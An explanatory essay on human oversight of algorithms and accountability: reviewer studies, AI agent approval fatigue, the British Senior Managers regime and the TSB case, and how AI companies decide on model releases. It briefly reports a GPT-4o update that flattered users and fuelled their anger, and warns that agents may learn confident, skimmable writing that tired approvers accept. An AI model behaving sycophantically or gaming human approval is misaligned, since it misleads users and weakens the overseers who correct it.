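Ben Green thinks governments rely on reviewers for oversight that most of them can't provide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, and others require that officials be free to override an algorithm. A third group requires human involvement to be "meaningful", as British law now does for organisations in general.

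Green objects to the first approach because an official can satisfy it by merely signing. The other two assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and he found little evidence that they reliably can. In his earlier experiments with Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also judged both their own accuracy and the algorithm's poorly.

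His second objection is that these policies can do harm even when officials follow them. A promise of human review can make a badly flawed algorithm seem acceptable. If the algorithm then makes a mistake, the agency that bought it and the company that sold it can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

Green would therefore make the institution responsible for justifying the algorithm before anyone reviews a case. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that people can carry out that oversight in practice. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public or its representatives had reviewed these justifications and approved its use.

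Robodebt is an example of what such a rule might catch. A reviewer checking one student's bill could have confirmed that the program had averaged her income correctly. But the mistake was using averages at all, which the government's own lawyers had warned about before the scheme began. An agency that had to defend the method in public would have found it harder to leave out the lawyers' advice.

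The proposal has drawbacks. Public review takes time, and a department determined to use an algorithm can write a persuasive justification for it, much as Australian officials told their Cabinet that no new law was needed. The proposal could also block an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials do. To avoid this, reviewers would have to compare the algorithm with the existing way of deciding, but agencies often have no good record of how accurate that is. Human review can also work, as the hotline in Allegheny County shows, although Green's rule would allow it there because the county could cite the evidence.

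### Reviewing AI agents

The reviewers in most of these studies judged one prediction at a time. An AI agent may search files, write code and send messages before it finishes a task, and the person who wants the task done is often also expected to supervise the agent. Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that current designs make this supervision unreliable. Agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than people can read them, and the agents also keep stopping to ask for permission. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention, which the researchers call approval fatigue.

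Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who expects to approve almost every request has little reason to read the next one closely.

Mitchell and colleagues also fear that supervising AI wears away the skills that supervisors need. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare occasions when it fails. A study of colonoscopies in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) partly supports this idea. It compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4%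 to 22.4%. The researchers did not assign the clinics at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

Poor supervision could also make later systems worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write that way, even when the confidence is unjustified.

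Among the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are:

- having people record their own view before they see the agent's;
- keeping requests for permission to the actions that need human judgement, and grouping related actions so that people can review them together;
- planting known errors to find out whether the reviewer notices them;
- scheduling breaks, and regular practice at doing the task without AI;
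- making sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the output.

Their paper contains no new experiment, so it can't show how well these measures would work together. The researchers acknowledge that users may dislike a system that makes them think harder, and that an employer could use records of missed errors to punish staff instead of giving them a rest.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts on the user's authority. Others expect better-aligned systems to make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown this, and that a system designed for people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. Even if agents become much more reliable, their remaining failures will be rarer and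 so harder for a supervisor to notice.

### The reviewer and the five conditions

Training, time and authority help most with the knowledge condition. The bank could teach the loan officer which kinds of applicant the model tends to get wrong, give him more time for each file and let him call the florist. He might then learn that she was in hospital when she missed the payment, as hotline staff in Allegheny County learned things from callers that weren't in the program's data. He still couldn't find out how the model weighs a late payment if the supplier keeps that secret.

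Formal authority only partly meets the power condition. The bank can give the officer a written right to override the score, as Article 14 will require for systems it covers. But he will rarely use it if his manager counts each override against him, or if he takes the blame for every loan that goes bad after one. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and about five seconds, which was probably enough to save Herzberg, but she could not control whether the car would brake if she failed to.

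The person in the loop has almost no control over whether one person makes the decision at one moment. Once the risk committee has voted for the cut-off at 600, even a well-trained reviewer cannot reopen the matter. Nor can someone who receives an agent's final report stop the emails it has already sent. Reviewers have a real choice only if whoever designs the process brings them in while the outcome can still change.

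The officer and Vasquez are already answerable, because the officer's name is on the letter and Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Other people decide whether a forum also questions the risk committee or the engineers who programmed the delay.

Two small changes would help the florist more than another training course would. The application form could include a space for explaining a late payment, and the bank could let the officer approve some loans to people who score below 600. The officer can suggest both changes, but the form's designer would have to make the first and the risk committee the second.

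## Does naming one accountable person change what organisations do?

The loan officer can't change the cut-off he applies, but someone more senior at the bank can. Since 2016 British law has made banks name the senior people who answer for each part of the business, including the parts that set rules like the cut-off. This is the most developed attempt to make individual accountability work in large organisations. The law has made it clearer who answers for what, and some evidence suggests it has changed how executives behave. There is much less evidence that it has prevented failures.

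### Why Britain started naming senior managers

In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported on what had gone wrong in British banks during and after the 2008 financial crisis. It concluded that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, and that no one is accountable unless a particular individual is.

Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covered banks from March 2016, insurers from December 2018 and most other financial firms from December 2019. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes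 the regime as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability. The regulators, however, regard the individual duties as additional to those of the board, which still answers for the firm's strategy.

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how the regime works:

1. The firm identifies its senior managers, such as the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the chairs of the board and its main committees. A regulator must approve them before they start.
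2. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. The firm must allocate certain responsibilities, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, to somebody.
3. The firm draws up a responsibilities map, which brings together how it is managed and who is responsible for what.
4. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the rules. They may delegate work, but must take reasonable steps in doing so.
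5. If something goes wrong, the regulator can look up who was responsible and ask what that person did about it.

Firms must check and certify every year that staff below senior manager level who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules cover other staff too. Firms must also exchange references going back six years, so that people with a bad record can't simply move to another employer.

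A breach by the bank does not automatically make a senior manager liable. Under what the law calls the duty of responsibility, the regulator must prove that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred;
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

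Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect. A regulator can also act against managers who personally break the conduct rules, and again has to show that their own behaviour fell short of the required standard.

If the florist's bank were British, the head of risk would probably be a senior manager, but the loan officer would not. The bank's records would show whether the head of risk was accountable for the cut-off at 600. Naming that person would fix one problem with treating the loan officer as the decision maker, because the person named could change the rule. But the forum, in Bovens's sense, would be the regulator, and the florist would have no right to make the head of risk explain anything to her.

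### TSB's failed migration

The regime's best-documented case concerns TSB, a bank that split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and expected to move it onto a version of Sabadell's system. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, were to build and run the new system with 85 subcontractors. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS. He had previously run SABIS's Spanish company.

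TSB moved most of its services over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress (Financial Planning Today, *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*). In December 2022 the FCA fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million (Mishcon de Reya, *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018*, 2023).

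In April 2023 the PRA also fined Abarca £81,620. According to its *Final Notice* (2023), the PRA took 15% of the £777,357 he had earned in the tax year before the migration, which came to £116,600, and then took off 30% because he agreed to settle. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, or had broken the rules deliberately.

The case against Abarca was mainly about a letter SABIS sent him on 5 April 2018, which said it was confident the new system would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was relying on assurances from four critical subcontractors, one of which had not yet replied. Three of the four assurances came with caveats about work still to do. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' assurances critically. On 17 April he told the board in writing that SABIS was prepared and that the board could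 rely on its confirmation, but the board did not receive the letter itself.

The PRA also faulted Abarca for not making TSB formally reassess SABIS after earlier trouble. TSB had already moved a few services, including its mobile app and cash machines, and every move had run into problems. A report that Abarca helped to write in October 2017 found that testing had missed some of the defects and that recovery had been too slow.

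Most of the large choices in the project belonged at least partly to other people.

| Choice | Who made it | What Abarca answered for |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to Sabadell's system | Sabadell expected the move when it made its bid, and TSB committed itself in December 2015. | Nothing, although he had helped to make the case for it. |
| Moving most services in one weekend | TSB, following Sabadell's usual method. | Nothing. |
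| Building and testing the system | SABIS and its subcontractors. | His supervision of SABIS. |
| Giving up the right to a copy of the Lloyds system | The board considered this on 10 April 2018. | Nothing. |
| Going live | The board delegated the approval to a sub-committee, which authorised a team of executives to begin. | Relying on SABIS's letter when he told the board that SABIS was ready. |

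The PRA therefore punished Abarca for his handling of one task within a decision that many people made, not for deciding to migrate. It could show that the task was his, and on that task he met most of the conditions in the single-decision-maker assumption. He knew that some tests were incomplete, he made his statement on a particular date, and he could have asked SABIS for more. He also had influence over the timetable, since he had been instrumental in postponing the migration the previous autumn.

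It is less clear that he could have changed the outcome. The technical causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA found that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but did not find that a further check would have prevented it. Others had also been warned. In October 2017 the chief risk officer gave the board a report raising the concern that TSB could not understand the risks it faced from SABIS's subcontractors. In January 2018 the bank's risk staff told its executives that an April migration would depart from three of the principles they had adopted to keep it safe.

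TSB also had the head of each business area sign a statement that the area was ready. The statements went to the board in a 972-page memo. Their wording was identical, apart from a paragraph about SABIS in Abarca's, so a director reading them would have learned very little about what any of the signatories had checked.

### Clearer records and less certain conduct

The regulators' own evidence on the regime is favourable. When the PRA surveyed banks and insurers for its 2020 evaluation, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. Firms cited better handovers between executives and clearer responsibilities on the board, among other examples. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors thought the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

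The PRA warned that a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates needs careful interpretation, since few executives would want to tell their supervisor that its main reform had achieved nothing. The sample was also small, covering less than 10% of about 1,500 institutions, as Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*. Everyone Reid interviewed about the regime asked for anonymity, which suggests that people in the industry are wary of discussing it openly.

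A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more informative because its respondents were employees. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is a modest improvement in a measure close to conduct, but the mix of respondents changed over those years, and there was no comparison group outside the regime.

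Pay is a more objective measure, since a bank can hold an executive to account by withholding part of a bonus. Firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's variable pay. But rules on bonuses existed before the regime, and the PRA could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

Penalties have been rare. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that between March 2016 and September 2020 the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. By April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Firms are supposed to tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. The PRA received 16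 such reports about senior managers in about four and a half years, or roughly one for every 490 senior posts it oversees.

These low numbers could mean that executives are behaving well or that nobody is looking very hard for misconduct. The PRA prefers a third explanation, that the regime works mainly through supervision. When it sets a bank a priority, it asks which senior manager is "on the hook" for delivering it. Executives who have to answer that question every few months may act differently even if they are never investigated. This explanation is plausible, and a count of fines wouldn't measure such effects.

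The regime's staggered start would allow a more convincing test than asking executives whether they have become more responsible. Researchers could compare complaints, fines and serious incidents at banks, which came under the regime in 2016, with those at insurers and investment firms, which came under it later. If naming senior managers prevents failures, banks should have improved first. The comparison would have to account for other changes in banking during those years.

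### Australia and the United States

Australia copied much of the British design. Its Banking Executive Accountability Regime began with the largest banks in July 2018. The broader Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and extended to insurers and pension funds a year later. Accountable executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain laws. If they fail, regulators can disqualify them and their employers must cut their bonuses, but the law sets no fine for that failure alone.

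*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023), by Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh, reported from interviews with people in the industry that the first version had made executives more diligent about risk. As in Britain, this evidence relies heavily on insiders' accounts. Enforcement has been no easier. In 2020 the bank Westpac agreed to pay 1.3 billion Australian dollars for breaking money-laundering laws, but the prudential regulator closed its own investigation the following year without finding a breach of the accountability regime. Much of Westpac's misconduct predated the regime.

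The United States took a narrower approach after Enron's collapse. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company must personally certify its financial reports. They state that they have reviewed each report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

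Executives who certified their company's accounts could still plead ignorance. Richard Scrushy, founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for false certification. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud and testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. His certification showed that he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false.

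Research on the Act as a whole suggests that conduct changed, but partly because managers switched from one way of making profits look better to another. They can adjust accounting estimates, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay, or they can change the business itself, perhaps by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, found that after 2002 the first method became less common and the second more common. The second can harm the company more, but it doesn't make the accounts false, so an executive can certify them honestly.

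The study can't separate the effect of certification from the effects of the Act's other measures or of finance departments' alarm after Enron. It does show why a fall in one kind of misconduct is weak evidence that accountability has worked. People who must answer for a particular number will take care over it, but some will find another way to get what they want.

### When having to justify oneself helps

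Experiments can isolate the effect of accountability because researchers decide who will have to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly specific conditions. People have to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. They also have to expect an audience that:

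- has views they don't know;
- cares about accuracy;
- cares about how they reached the judgement more than about how it turned out;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

If any of these is missing, accountability can do little or make matters worse. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view, which saves them working out their own. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments that they were right. People who expect to be judged on results may continue a failing project in the hope of rescuing it. Thinking harder does not always help either. In some experiments, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details because they were trying to use everything they had been told.

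The British regime meets several of these conditions. Senior managers know from their first day that they may have to explain themselves to an expert regulator with a legal right to ask. The legal standard, whether they took reasonable steps, also concerns the process rather than the result. But regulators mostly investigate after a failure, when a warning that seemed minor at the time looks obvious. A manager who expects this may feel accountable for the outcome despite this standard.

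In September 2017, almost a month before its board approved the new plan, TSB announced that it would migrate early in 2018. The PRA accepts that TSB and Abarca always intended to wait until the system was ready. But Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that executives who justify a date after announcing it are more likely to defend it than to question it. A bank that wanted its executives to be more self-critical would ask them to justify the date before announcing it.

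In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affects people working with machines. Volunteers carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes failed. Those who had been told they would have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to flag (errors of omission). They also followed the aid's advice less often when more reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

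This supports having a reviewer check an AI system, but it matters what the reviewer is accountable for. The florist's loan officer has to account to his branch manager for clearing thirty files a day, which gives him a reason to be fast. To get the benefit that Skitka and colleagues found, the bank would have to question him about whether his decisions were right.

An earlier study of airline pilots, by Mosier, Skitka and others (1998), found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may also already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them, in which case naming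 them in a document would change little.

### Who answers for a bank's AI

Britain has no AI-specific regulations for financial firms, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, so regulators apply the existing regime to AI. The senior manager who answers for lending also answers for the model that scores borrowers, and a bank's chief operations officer answers for its technology. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms in November 2026 that the regime covers AI agents and that the obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

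It is less clear what those managers have to do. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers over harm caused by AI. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. According to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

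Senior managers need to show that they understand and control what they are responsible for. RPC's *AI in financial services* relays the committee's concern that this is hard to do with a system nobody can explain, and that the difficulty could be holding firms back. However, reasonable steps need not include explaining every score. Without knowing how a model weighs a late payment, a head of lending could still test it on past applicants, track complaints, and keep the means to switch it off.

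Managers can get a fair idea from the TSB case of what would not be enough. A head of lending who accepts a supplier's letter saying its model is accurate and fair, and passes that assurance to the board, is in much the same position as Abarca. AI agents make the task harder in one respect. Someone could read the results of SABIS's outstanding tests once they finished, but an agent that passes every test in April may meet a situation in June that nobody tested.

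### Cutting the paperwork

While regulators were extending the regime to AI, the government proposed reforms in July 2025 that it and the regulators hoped would halve the regime's burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded from a decade's experience that several legal requirements brought no additional improvement in governance or conduct.

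Certification drew the most criticism. Large firms told the Treasury that they carried out thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. These responses are useful evidence that a regime can produce records without changing much else, but they come largely from the firms that pay for the assessments. A small minority of respondents thought certification did encourage accountability below the top level.

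The first changes took effect in April 2026 and mostly simplified procedures, such as criminal record checks and the rule on temporary replacements for senior managers. The regulators proposed larger changes on 22 October. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), firms would no longer have to certify about 139,000 staff but would still have to make sure these staff were competent and suitable. For some senior posts, firms would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. The FCA estimates that firms would save £229.9 million a year.

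The central idea would remain, since senior managers, including those the regulator had not approved in advance, would still have a duty to take reasonable steps. But the FCA acknowledges that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could become senior managers. The consultation closes in January 2027, and the changes depend on a bill that Parliament has not yet passed.

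If the reforms go ahead, they will test which parts of the regime mattered. If conduct stays the same after 139,000 people lose their certificates, the Treasury will have been right that certification was mostly paperwork. This test will require measuring conduct before and after the change.

### Scapegoats, defensive records and empty posts

The first worry about naming one person is that the organisation will use them as a scapegoat. The regulators fined no other individual over TSB's migration, although the board had approved it and others had seen warnings. But Abarca was a much fairer target than the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone. He had the authority to question SABIS, staff to help him and a salary that reflected the job. The bank also paid a fine almost 600 times as large as his, so his fine did not replace the bank's. The danger would be greater at a firm that gave someone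 the responsibility without the power to carry it out. The regulators' approval of senior managers is one protection against this, but the reforms would remove it for some posts.

Accountable people may also spend their time building a defence. TSB's 972-page memo, full of identical statements, looks like the work of people who wanted a record of having been careful. Lerner and Tetlock's review gives reason to expect more of this whenever people fear being judged on the outcome. In Abarca's case, a letter from the supplier and his signature on the required statement did not satisfy the PRA, because he had not questioned what the letter said. If regulators keep taking this approach, records will do little to protect managers who have not checked anything. But Abarca settled, so no tribunal has decided how much checking would have been enough, and cautious executives may respond by commissioning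 still more reports.

Some people may refuse a job that makes them personally accountable. Before the regime began, firms feared that candidates would avoid senior posts, but most later told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them recruiting people with the skills they needed. Some had trouble attracting candidates from technology and digital services, partly because those skills were in demand everywhere and partly because people outside finance did not know the regime. The PRA had too little data to say whether the regime had put off outsiders in general. It also heard that firms might avoid risk by replacing each senior manager with someone similar.

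The law asks managers only to take reasonable steps, so the usual view is that a competent manager has little to fear. That should reassure a finance director, who has decades of practice to go by, more than a technology executive whose bank wants to let AI agents handle customers' money, because nobody yet knows what steps would be reasonable there. Clearer guidance from the FCA would probably do more to fill the technology post than a higher salary.

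## Who decides whether an AI company releases a model?

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, sometimes together with one other officer. Unlike senior managers at British banks, these people don't need a regulator's approval to take the job. Their authority is also limited in practice, because employees, investors and the US government have all reversed decisions by people who had the formal right to make them.

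### The written procedures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A release that falls under it goes through five steps:

1. Staff test what the model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
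2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or recommends stronger protections.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
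5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group can't block a release or "filibuster", because the framework lets the company's leadership decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Members therefore depend on the leadership for reappointment, even if they often recommend delaying its launches.

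In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the change, obtained terms that strengthened the board's committee by letting it halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It centres on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft each report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. Afterwards they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,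 an independent body that Anthropic created in 2023 to elect some of the company's directors.

A model released between two Risk Reports doesn't get its own report. The officer still has to approve relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If the increase in capability is smaller, much of the reasoning behind the release may predate the model.

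The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a company's model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Suppose Anthropic concluded that models like its own made a biological attack much more likely, but wanted to release one anyway because a rival was already selling one. The two executives could not approve the release by themselves. However, the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls about what the policy means, so one of the two people whose power the rule limits has a large say in whether it applies.

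OpenAI may relax its safeguards without an extra approval if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer about who decides. Under the versions published in 2025, staff must write a safety case, an argument that the risks are acceptable, for any model that reaches a critical level of capability. The company can't make the model generally available until the "appropriate corporate governance function" finds the case adequate. The February version gave three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous model. It didn't list their members or specify who would settle a disagreement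 between them. The September version extended the reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal critics and usually outside experts | Not specified |
| Who approves | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | An internal governance body |
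| Who can reverse | The board; its safety committee can also halt a release | Nobody named in the policy, although the board has its usual authority over the chief executive | Not specified |
| Who is merely told | Employees who ask for a summary | The board and the Trust; at least 200 employees see the full report | Governments, if a model poses a serious public danger |

On paper, OpenAI's chief executive comes close to being a single decision maker. The chief executive is identifiable, chooses at a definite time, can refuse, and has to answer to a board. The knowledge condition is the hardest to meet, because the chief executive sees the test results only after staff have condensed them into reports and the advisory group has interpreted the reports.

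### Commitment 8

The European Union's approach is to divide responsibility for risk among several people. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Commitment 8 of its safety chapter distinguishes four responsibilities for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause:

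- oversight, which means supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks;
- ownership, which means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents;
- support and monitoring, which means helping the risk managers and checking their work, including by carrying out risk assessments;
- assurance, which means giving the board or a similar body evidence that the arrangements are adequate.

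A company allocates these responsibilities, in whatever way suits its structure, across five levels: the board in its supervisory role (or another independent body), the top executives, the operational teams and, if the company has them, the internal auditors and the external auditors.

The Code also describes an arrangement that it counts as good enough. A board committee has oversight, and the executives who run research and product development own the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring, and must not also run research or product development. Someone like the head of internal audit provides assurance.

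The Challenger launch decision illustrates the reason for separating the monitor from the business. Robert Lund presented the engineers' argument against launching and then, as a manager, helped to reverse it. Under the Code's arrangement, someone else would have held the managerial role, so Lund would not have had to overrule himself, though the other person could still have given in to the same pressure.

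Giving one named officer the final say settles who approves a release and who prevails if the head of research and the chief risk officer disagree. Commitment 8 doesn't specify either. If a company released a dangerous model, an investigator working from Commitment 8 could ask the head of research why she accepted the risk, the chief risk officer whether he warned her, and the board committee what it did about the warning. Each would have a separate question to answer, but each could also blame the others.

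Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer combines several of these jobs. The officer approves deployments, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives reports of violations. Staff can also report violations to at least one executive outside the officer's chain of command. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Anyone who both ran research and monitored its risks would break the Code's separation rule, but a company could comply by giving the monitoring to somebody else.

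OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, summarises how the company meets its legal duties in Europe and California. For EU purposes, it gives oversight to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. It doesn't name who holds the other three responsibilities, though the fuller document behind it may. For deployment decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides. The Irish directors therefore oversee risks that an executive of another company in the group has accepted. Consulting outside experts is optional.

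### Testers without a veto

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. In an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update and began to withdraw it days later.

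The testers took part in this decision but could not block the launch. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so the testers had only their unease to set against favourable numbers. The company said the launch was the wrong call without identifying who had made it, and promised that such problems could block future launches. Flattery was not one of the severe harms in the Preparedness Framework, so the case provides little evidence of how the Safety Advisory Group works.

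Deadlines also limit what testers can do. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The people who approve a release may also be relying on an inaccurate description of its safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's classifiers against biological weapons had not covered these chats for 11 months. To its credit, Anthropic had disclosed the gap itself in its August Risk Report, which also downgraded a verdict from the February report. But an executive approving a Risk Report can only weigh the safeguards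 its writers know about, and either nobody had told the writers that these classifiers were off or the writers had not passed it on.

Earlier lapses were smaller. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that one round of evaluations in 2024 finished three days late. Some of those tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which could have made the model look less capable than it was.

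Interviews suggest that technology workers responsible for AI ethics find it hard to act on their concerns. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, reports that these workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to express ethical problems in the metrics by which their colleagues were judged. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and many felt that raising a problem put them personally at risk.

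Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and found that most of the practitioners' organisations dealt with ethical problems reactively, often after outside pressure. For *It's about Power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who worked in software and interviewed 21. They concluded that even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns.

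People with frustrating experiences may be more likely to volunteer for such interviews, and researchers will find little trace of a manager quietly dropping a feature after a colleague objects. Most of these workers also dealt with matters such as fairness and privacy, and many lacked the defined place in the release procedure that a safety team at OpenAI or Anthropic has. The studies are therefore better evidence of how staff lose arguments than of how often frontier safety teams lose them.

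### Five days in November 2023

Employees can have far more power when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its clear authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the decision lasted less than a week.

- **Friday 17 November.** Four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Greg Brockman lost his position as chair and resigned. Microsoft, which had committed about 13 billion dollars to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, heard shortly before the public did.
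- **The weekend.** Investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, supported it, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.
- **Monday 20 November.** More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
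- **Late on Tuesday 21 November.** OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

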